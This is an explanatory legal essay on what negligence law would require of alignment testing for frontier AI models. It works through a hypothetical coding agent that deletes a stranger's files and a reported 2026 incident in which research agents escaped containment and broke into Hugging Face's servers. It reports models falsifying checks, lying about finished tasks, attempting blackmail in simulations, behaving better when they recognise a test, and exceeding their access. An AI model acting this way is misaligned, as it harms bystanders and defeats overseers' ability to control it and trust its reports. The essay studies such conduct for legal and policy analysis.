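# What negligence law would require of alignment testing for frontier AI models

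## Negligence law and alignment testing: the background

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. It applies to drivers, surgeons and drug manufacturers, and also to companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These models sometimes act against what their developer or user intends, without being told to. Researchers call that tendency misalignment, and they call tests for it alignment testing. If a company tests badly or skips a test, and somebody is hurt, a court may have to decide whether the company was careful enough. Courts have only begun to hear claims about frontier models, but the claims are arriving quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight new complaints by state attorneys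 general and five by private plaintiffs.

### How developers build and release a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Programmers write this function in ordinary software, but in a frontier model it consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights, that a training process sets and engineers largely cannot interpret. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains this process for lawyers, starting with pre-training. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough rounds of this on much of the text on the internet, the model can predict text well but can do nothing else.

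Post-training makes the model useful. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or train a second model on human judgements and use its scores to correct the original model (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A newer method gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right answers. Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The developer then adds standing instructions (a system prompt) and often tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. With tools, the model can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision.

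Post-training can introduce misalignment. An automatic grader may have flaws, and a model that exploits them scores as well as one that does the task properly. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent developers a questionnaire for a risk report it published in May 2026. In their answers, which Ramakrishnan quotes, companies reported models that falsified checks, lied to users about having finished a task, or took reckless measures to complete a hard one. METR inferred that training had rewarded such conduct. Nobody can simply identify these tendencies by inspecting the weights, so developers have to look for them mainly by watching what the model does.

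A developer can deploy a finished model in several ways. In a closed release, users send requests through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor, correct or withdraw the model. In an open release, the developer posts the weights on the internet, where anyone can copy and alter them and nobody can recall them. Some developers give selected outsiders access first. In internal deployment, companies use their newest models themselves, chiefly to speed up their own research. This may happen long before a public release or without one.

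### When developers test, and what they test for

There are four natural times to test a model's alignment. During training, researchers can test successive versions while unwanted behaviour is still comparatively easy to train away. Before internal deployment, they can check how the model behaves before it gets access to the company's own systems. Accidents have already happened at this stage. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Testing only before public release would be too late to prevent such an accident. Before release, the developer tests the version it plans to release and reports the results in a system card, the document it publishes with the model. After an update, the developer has to test again, because new weights or a new system prompt can change behaviour that earlier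 tests found acceptable. Developers also rely on this testing record in court. In response to a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI pleaded that it had tested thoroughly "before and after releasing each model".

A hypothetical case shows how alignment testing differs from related kinds of testing. A company is about to release a coding agent. Its usual programme includes a test in which the agent runs out of disk space halfway through a job and can either ask the user what to do or delete files it has no permission to touch. The test takes four days, and the team skips it because the launch date is close. Two months later, a web designer asks the agent to move a client's site to a rented server. The disk fills up, and the agent makes room by deleting a folder containing nine years of pictures that belong to another customer of the same server, a photographer who has never used the product.

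A capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, would have shown that the agent knows how to delete a folder, which everyone wanted it to know. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. A red team might have found a prompt that gets the agent to wipe a stranger's files, but the web designer typed no such prompt. The skipped test concerned what the agent tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, and good results on the other two kinds of test are little evidence of that. The kinds overlap in practice, since a red team can also look for misalignment. Ramakrishnan discusses "capability and propensity evaluations" together, and notes that most of the evaluation work developers have disclosed concerns catastrophic risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

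Alignment tests are also harder to interpret. Testers typically put the model in a made-up situation and see what it does. In simulated test cases that Anthropic published in June 2025, models attempted blackmail and murder. Researchers still disagree about how much such experiments reveal about how models behave outside them, and a court deciding whether a developer was negligent to skip a test would face the same disagreement.

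### The four elements

The photographer sues the developer. She has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. She bears the burden of proof on disputed facts and must show that her version is more likely than not to be true, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*.

Duty is the legal obligation to take care, and the judge decides whether it exists. Americans owe a general duty of reasonable care to avoid harming other people's persons or property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this duty as owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The duty does not come from contract, so it does not matter that the photographer never agreed to the developer's terms. In California, a judge may make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. The judge considers the whole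 category of conduct, such as careless release of coding agents, and leaves the details of the particular release to the jury.

Breach is conduct below the standard of care, the level of caution that a reasonably careful actor would show in the circumstances. The judge states the standard, and the jury applies it unless the evidence is so one-sided that reasonable people could not differ. In California, the judge reads the jurors No. 401, one of the standard instructions published by the state's Judicial Council. The law firm Nakase Wade reprints it with its supporting authorities in *401. Basic Standard of Care*. The instruction defines negligence as not taking reasonable care to keep oneself and other people from harm. It covers omissions as well as acts, so a defendant can be negligent for doing what a reasonably careful person in the same position would have avoided, or for leaving out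 a step that such a person would have taken. At the end, the judge tells the jurors that they "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation.

That is the whole substance of No. 401, which contains no formula for weighing costs against risks and no list of required tests. Its wording is the same for a software company as for a cyclist. Under the authorities that accompany it, the standard stays constant while the amount of care varies with the risk. A developer also cannot plead its own ignorance. According to Choi, every developer would be expected to know what a reasonably prudent one knows, including commonly used techniques, but not to adopt cutting-edge research that has yet to enter common practice. In the invented case, the instruction covers the skipped test because it is a failure to act, but the parties can still dispute whether skipping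 it was unreasonable. The photographer's lawyer will point out that the company had put the test in its own programme. The company may reply that its other tests checked for much the same problems, and that nobody can test for everything.

Causation links the breach to the injury, and it too is normally a question for the jury. The photographer can probably prove from the server's logs that the agent deleted her folder, but she must also show that the injury would not have happened if the company had run the test, because the agent would have failed it and the company would then have fixed the fault or held back the release. Lawyers call this but-for causation. The injury must also not be too remote or unforeseeable a result of the breach, a requirement known as proximate cause. Choi gives little weight to the argument that the model is an independent actor whose conduct breaks the chain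 of causation, and California has since passed a statute that bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Damage means an actual injury of a kind the law recognises. If the agent had stopped just before wiping the pictures, the decision to skip the test would have been equally careless, but the photographer would have no claim. The standard cases are bodily harm and damage to property, for which the jury decides the amount of compensation. But in 2019, in litigation over a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the defendant had no duty to guard against purely economic loss, meaning loss that did not arise from injury to a person or to property. The photographer's claim therefore depends largely on whether the wiped pictures count as damaged property or only as lost income. The judge would decide that as a question of duty, perhaps before a jury is chosen.

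California's jury instructions reflect this division of labour. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) lists three elements: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing it. Duty is not listed because the judge has already decided it. The first question on the verdict form is whether the defendant was negligent, and if the jury answers no, the case ends. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so No. 401 has much of its effect through lawyers' guesses about how a jury would apply it. In England, a judge sitting alone almost always decides the whole of a negligence case.

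### Why negligence and not some other liability

Products liability is the body of law on injuries from defective products that someone has sold or distributed. The court looks mainly at the product, whereas in negligence it looks at the defendant's conduct. A bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand may be defective however carefully the bottler worked, although several of the tests for a defect come close to a test of reasonable care. The photographer could sue under products liability, but she would first have to persuade the court that a coding agent is a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its own filings, as the National Law Review reported in May 2026. But a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the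 chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a product; the parties have since agreed to settle. Even a general ruling that models are products would not cover internal deployment, where the company has not sold or distributed anything.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The developer would owe the photographer the same amount whether it had skipped the test or run every test known to the field. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much value it has for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development might conceivably qualify, but courts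 are reluctant to lengthen the list, and they usually decline to apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. Scholars disagree about whether courts should make an exception for frontier models.

That leaves negligence, which requires neither a sale nor a ruling that the activity is abnormally dangerous. It covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others, and Ramakrishnan concludes that it is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. He also favours negligence as a matter of policy, which might make a reader cautious, but scholars who want strict liability for AI have little reason to dispute his reading of existing law, because they are mostly arguing that the law should change. How a court would apply negligence to a frontier developer's testing is much less certain, because there is so little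 case law on general-purpose models.

Tort law in the United States also varies by state. It is mostly made by state judges case by case, with some changes by statute, and the states already differ on points that matter to developers. An appeals court in Missouri has held that a ride-hailing app is a product, while a trial court in California held that social media platforms are not, and let the negligence claims against them proceed. States have also split over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues take this as a sign of how they may split over the misuse of AI. If a court classed the photographer's loss as purely economic, her claim would probably fail in California, but a minority of American courts allow such claims when they see a way to limit the liability.

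## To whom a developer owes care, and for which harms

American courts presume that people ordinarily owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm, and ordinarily owe no duty of care if their conduct creates no such risk. Stapleton (2009) finds these two rules in sections 7 and 37 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow but may reject. The idea dates back at least to an English case of 1883, *Heaven v. Pender*, which CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter, quotes for the view that a duty arises whenever anyone of ordinary sense would see that carelessness might cause "injury to the person or property of the other".

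Physical harm here means bodily injury or damage to land and tangible things. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose or wrecks a pump at a waterworks causes physical harm. The photographer's deleted pictures are a less certain case because they may not count as property.

Stapleton objects that the Restatement does not define what it means to create a risk. The gap hardly matters for a company that builds an agent and deploys it on customers' computers. It matters more for an outside firm that the developer hires to test the model. If the firm overlooks a fault, it could argue that it only failed to remove a risk somebody else had created. Ramakrishnan would hold a for-profit tester liable if its failure was egregious enough, and thinks that non-profit testers should perhaps have complete immunity.

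### Financial and emotional loss

In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, California's leading decision on financial loss, businesses sued over income they lost because of a months-long gas leak, which they said had severely harmed the economy of a Los Angeles suburb. They recovered nothing because none of them alleged personal injury or property damage. But someone whose property the defendant damaged can also claim the income lost as a result, so if the photographer's pictures count as property, she can ask for the fees they would have earned.

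A court applied the rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and an outsider relied on it when lending the client money. The lender lost the money and could not recover it from the accountants, because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with them. Courts worry that without such a limit, one careless statement could make someone liable to an indefinite number of people.

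Ramakrishnan tests the rule on an agent whose user tells it to keep an online business profitable, and which decides to defraud an innocent person of her money. If the developer was careless in building and releasing the agent, he thinks the developer obviously ought to pay, but under existing doctrine it is in the same position as the accountants. He compares this to a stock trader who carelessly lets his parrot escape. If a stranger buys shares because of what the bird seems to predict about the market, the trader owes the stranger nothing. The doctrine on financial loss does not distinguish the two cases, though most people would see a great difference between a chattering parrot and an agent that cheats people.

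Ramakrishnan's example of emotional harm is a chatbot that interacts with an underage user in a sexualised way and leaves the child severely distressed. Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing distress only in narrow circumstances, such as when a person sees a close relative killed or is in physical danger himself. They have also allowed claims within a few special relationships, such as that between an undertaker and a dead person's family, but selling someone a product has rarely been enough to create the duty. In 2011 a New Jersey court rejected a claim by vegetarians against a restaurant that had served them food containing meat. If the child went on to injure himself, the harm would be physical and the ordinary duty would apply, though he would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

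### A duty modelled on crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan would fill these gaps with a new duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did the same. Intentional torts are civil wrongs, such as deceit and false imprisonment, that ordinarily require intent. Because the duty would be one of care, a developer that had carefully tested its agent for a tendency to defraud would not be liable merely because the agent later defrauded somebody.

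He settles on this wording after rejecting broader ones. A general duty to avoid causing severe distress could make a developer liable for retiring a model that users had become attached to. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, described its withdrawal as a bereavement. A general duty not to enable fraud could make a programmer liable for teaching a teenager to program if the teenager later used that skill to steal.

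He offers four arguments for the narrower duty. First, developers have promised governments, including the US government, that they will guard against such behaviour, and he thinks courts could hold them to that promise. Second, tort law has gained new duties before when it no longer matched strong public beliefs about responsibility, as happened with privacy. Third, people who reasonably rely on a model's output depend on the developer's care, and courts have been more willing to protect financial interests where one side depends so heavily on the other. Fourth, the developer made the agent, including its disposition to cheat.

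The promises are a weak basis because a fraud victim will seldom have relied on them, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. He answers that governments relied on them on the public's behalf when they held back from regulating. The appeal to public belief rests on his own estimate of what a large majority would think. The last argument is stronger, and he finds some support for it in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated it, although the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. On that reasoning, a developer whose own tests had caught a model deceiving people would be in much the same position as the bank.

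Still, there are serious objections to the new duty. A dissenting judge in *Moore* thought the ordinary rule on financial loss should have barred the claim, and the majority was dealing with a human employee, who can commit fraud in the legal sense. Deceit depends on what the deceiver knew and intended, so a court applying the duty to a model would have to decide what counts as the equivalent or drop that element, which would extend the duty to honest mistakes. The duty would also let victims sue for negligence in areas where legislatures and courts have deliberately required something worse than carelessness. Ramakrishnan concedes that extending it to a model that publishes private facts would take aggressive judicial development, since the existing tort requires recklessness. He also hesitates to include victims who relied on a model unreasonably, because liability to them could become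 very broad. A judge who shared his view of the fraud case might still prefer to leave the change to the legislature.

### What a developer should have foreseen

Even when the harm is physical, a developer need only guard against foreseeable risks. Some state courts treat foreseeability as part of duty, while others have removed it from the duty question, as the Restatement recommends (Steenson, 2023). If it is part of duty, a judge can dismiss the photographer's case by ruling that nobody could have expected a coding agent to delete a stranger's files, whereas if it is part of breach, she can usually put that question to the jury.

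What a developer ought to have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, counts against it just as actual knowledge does. The best-known authority on testing is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), in which a federal appeals court applied Texas law to the makers of asbestos insulation. Clarence Borel had worked with their products since the late 1930s and learned how dangerous the dust was only in 1969, from his doctors. The manufacturers said that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. But an expert testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects were published before 1935, and the evidence tended to show that none of the manufacturers had ever tested their products' effects on the men who installed them. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert and has a duty to test, so the jury could find that the danger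 had been foreseeable.

*Borel* has limits as a precedent for alignment testing. The successful claim was in strict products liability, and the same jury found that two of the manufacturers had not been negligent. The court considered the two standards essentially similar in failure-to-warn cases and let the inconsistency stand. The hazard was also already documented in the medical literature. A tendency that nobody has yet seen in any model is a harder case, and later asbestos law gives the developer some protection. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning*, the California courts allowed manufacturers to present evidence that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk, according to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Owens Corning Fiberglass Corp*.

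Together, the two cases suggest that a court would treat a developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown at the time. For the coding agent, that includes the result of the disk-space test. The company cannot claim it did not know the agent would delete other people's files if four days of testing would have shown this.

### The model's own misconduct and misuse by others

Suppose instead that the web designer had a grudge against the photographer and told the agent to delete her folder. The developer would invoke the rule that private persons have no general duty to protect others from the crimes of third parties. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reprints a New Hampshire decision about a sexual assault on a landlord's premises. The court called this rule and the duty not to expose others to unreasonable risk "seemingly contradictory" principles.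 In a misuse case like this one, the photographer would rely on the second principle, and the judge would have to choose between them.

When an agent deletes a folder on its own, no criminal third party is involved. The developer might argue that the model is the third party, but a model is not a legal person, its dispositions come from the developer's training, and California's statute bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The case for a developer's duty is therefore stronger for alignment testing than for safeguards against malicious users.

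The distinction can be unclear when a user gives the model a dangerous task and the model goes further than anyone asked. This happened in July 2026, when a developer was using its own model.

### Testing as a source of harm: the Hugging Face incident

A company can owe a duty of care before it releases a model, because the duty applies to conduct that creates a risk, and running the model on the company's own computers can create one.

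OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. Some of the agents running on these models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed instances of both in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired it and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

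The tests measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and on July 11 they broke into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over that weekend they spread through several of its internal clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day, nine days after it began. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, instead alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company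 learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The harm could have been much worse, but most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was in a mode that only simulates the result.

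California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a group of nonprofits similarly cites the published warnings of five developers. Such warnings make it hard for a company to claim it was surprised, but some are stronger evidence than others. A chief executive's remark that AI may end the world does little to show that the company could foresee a particular test damaging a stranger's servers.

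In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to closer evidence, a May 11 paper that introduced ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks OpenAI was running. Its sixteen authors included people from OpenAI. In their trials, GPT-5.5 obtained the proof of a successful attack 210 times, but 90 of those did not count because the model had exploited a flaw other than the assigned one. Exploiting the wrong flaw in a practice target is quite different from attacking another company, but a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. By late May, OpenAI's own staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

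California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the occasions before the break-in bear on whether it was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's public reply that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it does not help a company argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Other laboratories have had similar accidents. Anthropic, for example, disclosed soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

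OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The second wording comes close to conceding that a careful company would have acted. But OpenAI referred to the benefit of hindsight in both statements, and a jury would have to judge it by what it knew or ought to have known in June and early July.

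A negligence claim by Hugging Face might also fail because of the kind of loss it suffered. It spent money on investigating and repairing the intrusion, but the agents apparently destroyed nothing. It could argue that a server it has to rebuild is damaged property, but a court might see only the cost of responding to a trespass. Ramakrishnan discusses an almost identical hypothetical, in which a model repeatedly enters somebody's database, does no tangible damage and forces the owner to spend heavily on protection. He concludes that existing tort law gives the owner no remedy. The claim would have been much stronger if the agents had wiped the servers, even though OpenAI's conduct up to that point would have been the same.

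California's suit avoids the difficulty because the state relies on its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would address it directly by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Cohen and colleagues consider it unsettled whether that statute could apply to a company whose AI agent broke in without human instruction. Under the proposed duty, a court would need to find only that the break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it and that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care to prevent it, not that OpenAI had committed the crime itself.

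## Weighing the cost of a test against the harm it could prevent

A developer that owes a duty of care still has to decide how much testing is enough, because tests cost money and can delay a release. American lawyers often approach such questions with a formula from a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in 1944.

### The barge and the absent bargee

The *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug first climbed across to check and adjust the lines. The tug had backed away only about seventy-five feet when the lines gave way. The six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was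 to look after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss. He went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. The owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

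B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, if a $100 precaution would prevent a one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000, omitting it is negligent, because $100 is less than the expected loss of $500.

Hand himself put no figures into the formula. He observed that in the short days of January, at the height of wartime traffic, tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and somebody was likely to do the work carelessly. But a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, and the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, and Hand took that as evidence that he had no excuse.

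### Each precaution on its own

Read literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk of an accident. That would be a mistake, because most precautions remove only part of a risk. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, puts the rule more exactly: it is negligent to omit a precaution if it would have reduced expected accident costs by more than it cost. Expected cost here means the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the risk is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, the test becomes

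B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where B is the extra cost of that one precaution. Economists call this the marginal form.

Ramakrishnan uses figures for an AI developer to make a point about insolvency, but they also show how the marginal form works. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion and, without any safety regime, has a 2% chance of happening. The developer can choose among three regimes.

| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Remaining expected loss | Extra cost of this step | Expected loss removed by this step |
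|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step is worth taking, although each removes less expected loss per dollar than the one before. The basic regime removes $200 of expected loss for every dollar spent, and the last step removes a little over $5. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent under the formula, even though it had removed three quarters of the risk.

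Now suppose a fourth regime costs $700 million in total and cuts the risk to 0.05%. The formula does not require it, because it costs $500 million more than the comprehensive regime and removes only another $100 million of expected loss. It would look like a bargain if compared with doing nothing, because it removes $3.9 billion of expected loss in total.

The marginal form also affects how lawyers argue. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) explains that a plaintiff will naturally start by naming a precaution the defendant did not take that would have cut the risk cheaply. The size of the defendant's safety budget is then a weak answer. A developer that spent $200 million on safety can still be negligent for skipping a test that would have cost $10,000.

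### What a test is worth

A test doesn't change the model, so it prevents harm only if it finds a fault and the developer then does something about it. This differs from a precaution such as a guard rail, which stops a car whether or not anyone has noticed the driver drifting.

Keeping a bargee aboard was a precaution of this kind. Hand thought the tug's men would have ignored any protest the bargee made about the lines, so his absence did not contribute to the breakaway, and the owner recovered in full for the damage from the collision. But if the bargee had been aboard, he would have gone below, found the leak and called the tugs, which could have saved the barge. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

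The value of a test can be worked out in the same way. Let p be the chance that the model has a certain fault, and h the chance that the fault, if it stays in the model, leads to a loss of size L. Without the test, the expected loss is p × h × L. Let d be the chance that the test detects the fault if it is there, and r the chance that the developer, having detected it, fixes it or holds the model back. The loss can still happen if the test misses the fault or the developer fails to act, so the test removes only the share d × r of the expected loss. It can also raise a false alarm, which costs money and prevents nothing. So

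value of the test = p × h × d × r × L − expected cost of false alarms

This is the right-hand side of the marginal Hand formula, with the change in probability broken into its parts.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that such a fault leads to a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million. If the test detects the fault half the time, and the developer fixes 80% of the faults it detects, the test reduces the expected loss by 40%, or $8 million. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and each false alarm costs $40 million in investigation and delay, false alarms cost about $2 million on average. The test is then worth about $6 million, and the formula requires it if running it costs less.

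The factor r could reward a developer for ignoring bad results, because a developer that never acts on them could argue that r was zero and the test was therefore worthless. A court should reject this argument. Hand asked what would have happened if the bargee had been aboard "and had done his duty to his employer", and a court should likewise assume that the developer would have responded to the result with reasonable care. The barge's owner could not make the tug's men listen, since they did not work for the owner, whereas a developer decides for itself whether to listen to its own testers. How the developer would actually have responded matters again when the plaintiff has to prove causation.

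### The cost of a week's delay

The main cost of a test is often the delay it causes, and the hard part is putting a dollar figure on that delay. If the test in the illustration costs little to run but delays the release by a week, the developer should run it if the delay costs $1 million and may skip it if the delay costs $30 million.

Suppose a test would delay a new model by a week, and the model will earn $30 million in profit a week for fifty weeks. If a competitor's model will make it obsolete on a fixed date, the developer loses a week's profit. If the delay instead moves the whole fifty weeks back, the developer still earns the $1.5 billion, and waiting a week for it costs about $3 million at a 10% annual return. A test expected to prevent between $3 million and $30 million in harm is therefore worth running only in the second case. A developer that argues the delay would have cost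 too much should have to show that it would have lost the sales rather than postponed them.

The developer should also have to show that the test had to cause any delay. Staff can run many tests while other work on the release continues, and the burden is then only their wages and the computing time. If the developer left a test until the last week, starting earlier was itself a precaution with little burden, and the plaintiff can instead argue that the developer should have taken that one.

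The photographer's case depends on this. Suppose the company should have put the chance of the disk-space fault at 10%. A faulty agent would delete somebody's files in one job out of 50,000, and would do ten million jobs before anyone corrected it. The resulting 200 deletions, at $25,000 each, would cost $5 million, or $500,000 after allowing for the 10% chance that the fault exists. The test is simple, so if d and r are each 90%, it is worth about $405,000. Four days' work by two engineers might cost $10,000, so skipping the test was clearly unreasonable if it would not have held up the launch. But if it would have delayed the launch by four days, at $3 million a week, the delay would have cost about $1.7 million, and skipping the test would have been reasonable under the formula. The photographer's lawyer would answer that the company could have started the test four days earlier, or launched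 on time with file deletion switched off until the test was finished.

That calculation adds up the losses of 200 people, most of whom are not in court, because the Hand formula compares total burdens with total losses. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, points out that lawyers rarely explain why they should add these interests together rather than compare them in another way. If a court compared the company's burden only with the photographer's own expected loss, hardly any test of a mass-market product would be worth its cost. But adding interests together allows a great many small inconveniences to outweigh one person's death, which many people would find hard to accept.

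### A second test that repeats the first

The marginal form strengthens the company's argument that its other tests already covered much the same ground. Suppose the developer of the model with the $10 billion risk has already run the first test, which catches half of all faults. A second test would also catch half of them if used alone. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, the second catches half of what the first missed and adds $4 million of value before accounting for false alarms. If it uses similar scenarios and catches only a tenth of what the first missed, it adds $800,000. If the second test costs $3 million, the developer should run it in the first case but not in the second.

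Judge Breyer dealt with a similar problem in *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (1988). A company that had lost money to forged cheques complained that its bank examined the signatures on only a small, random share of cheques. As Jaeger recounts, examining every cheque would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any additional forgeries. The company argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. The court disagreed and ruled for the bank.

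The bank could point to evidence of what the extra checks would have achieved. A developer that relies on overlap between tests needs similar evidence, such as a record of which faults each test caught in earlier models. Tests with similar names may catch different faults. If the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, even two tests that look different may both fail.

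### When nobody knows the probability

One objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are invented. Hand conceded in a later case, which Gilles quotes, that the cost of care is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can ever estimate in figures, and often not even that. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, thinks the problem is worse for AI because the burden of ensuring that a neural network never errs has no clear limit and there is little data on how often one will fail. He expects courts to rely on hindsight and infer from the accident that the developer was careless.

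The objection about burden is weaker than it looks, because the burden in the marginal form is the cost of a particular test, not the cost of making a model perfect. The developer usually knows roughly what that test would cost.

The probability of the fault is harder to estimate, but a court often does not need an exact figure. It can calculate how high the probability must be to justify the cost of the test. Using the earlier figures and ignoring false alarms, a $1 million test is worth running if the chance of the fault is above one in 400. A developer would struggle to argue that the chance was lower than that for a tendency several earlier models have shown. A $100 million test would need a chance above one in four, which a plaintiff would struggle to show. The method does not settle the question when honest estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they may for a kind of fault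 nobody has seen yet.

Hindsight can inflate the value jurors assign to a test. After an accident, they know that the fault existed and that it caused the loss. If they therefore set p and h at 100%, they will value the test at $4 billion, although it was worth $8 million before the release. Jurors are supposed to judge the developer by what it could have foreseen at the time, but they may find it difficult to ignore what they know.

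Htin would improve the estimates by requiring companies that deploy AI systems to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Insurers could help too, because a company will adopt a safety measure if doing so lowers its premium by more than the measure costs. This should work for common accidents such as deleted files. It is much less promising for catastrophes, since we cannot use a database to estimate the frequency of events that have never happened.

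Even good data would not settle every case, because somebody still has to put a value on the harm. Gilles imagines a surgeon who could order $1,000 of tests to avoid a 1% chance that the patient loses the use of a leg. The tests are worth ordering if the use of a leg is worth more than $100,000.

Weil (2023), in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, makes a more basic objection. He disputes the formula even as an ideal, whereas many lawyers still treat it as one while accepting that the figures are usually missing. The earlier illustration suggests a possible reason for his view. After the developer has run its test, an expected loss of $12 million remains. If nothing more is worth doing and harm then occurs, the developer owes nothing and the victims bear the loss. This is more an argument for strict liability than about how to decide whether a developer was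 careless.

### When a remote catastrophe dominates the sum

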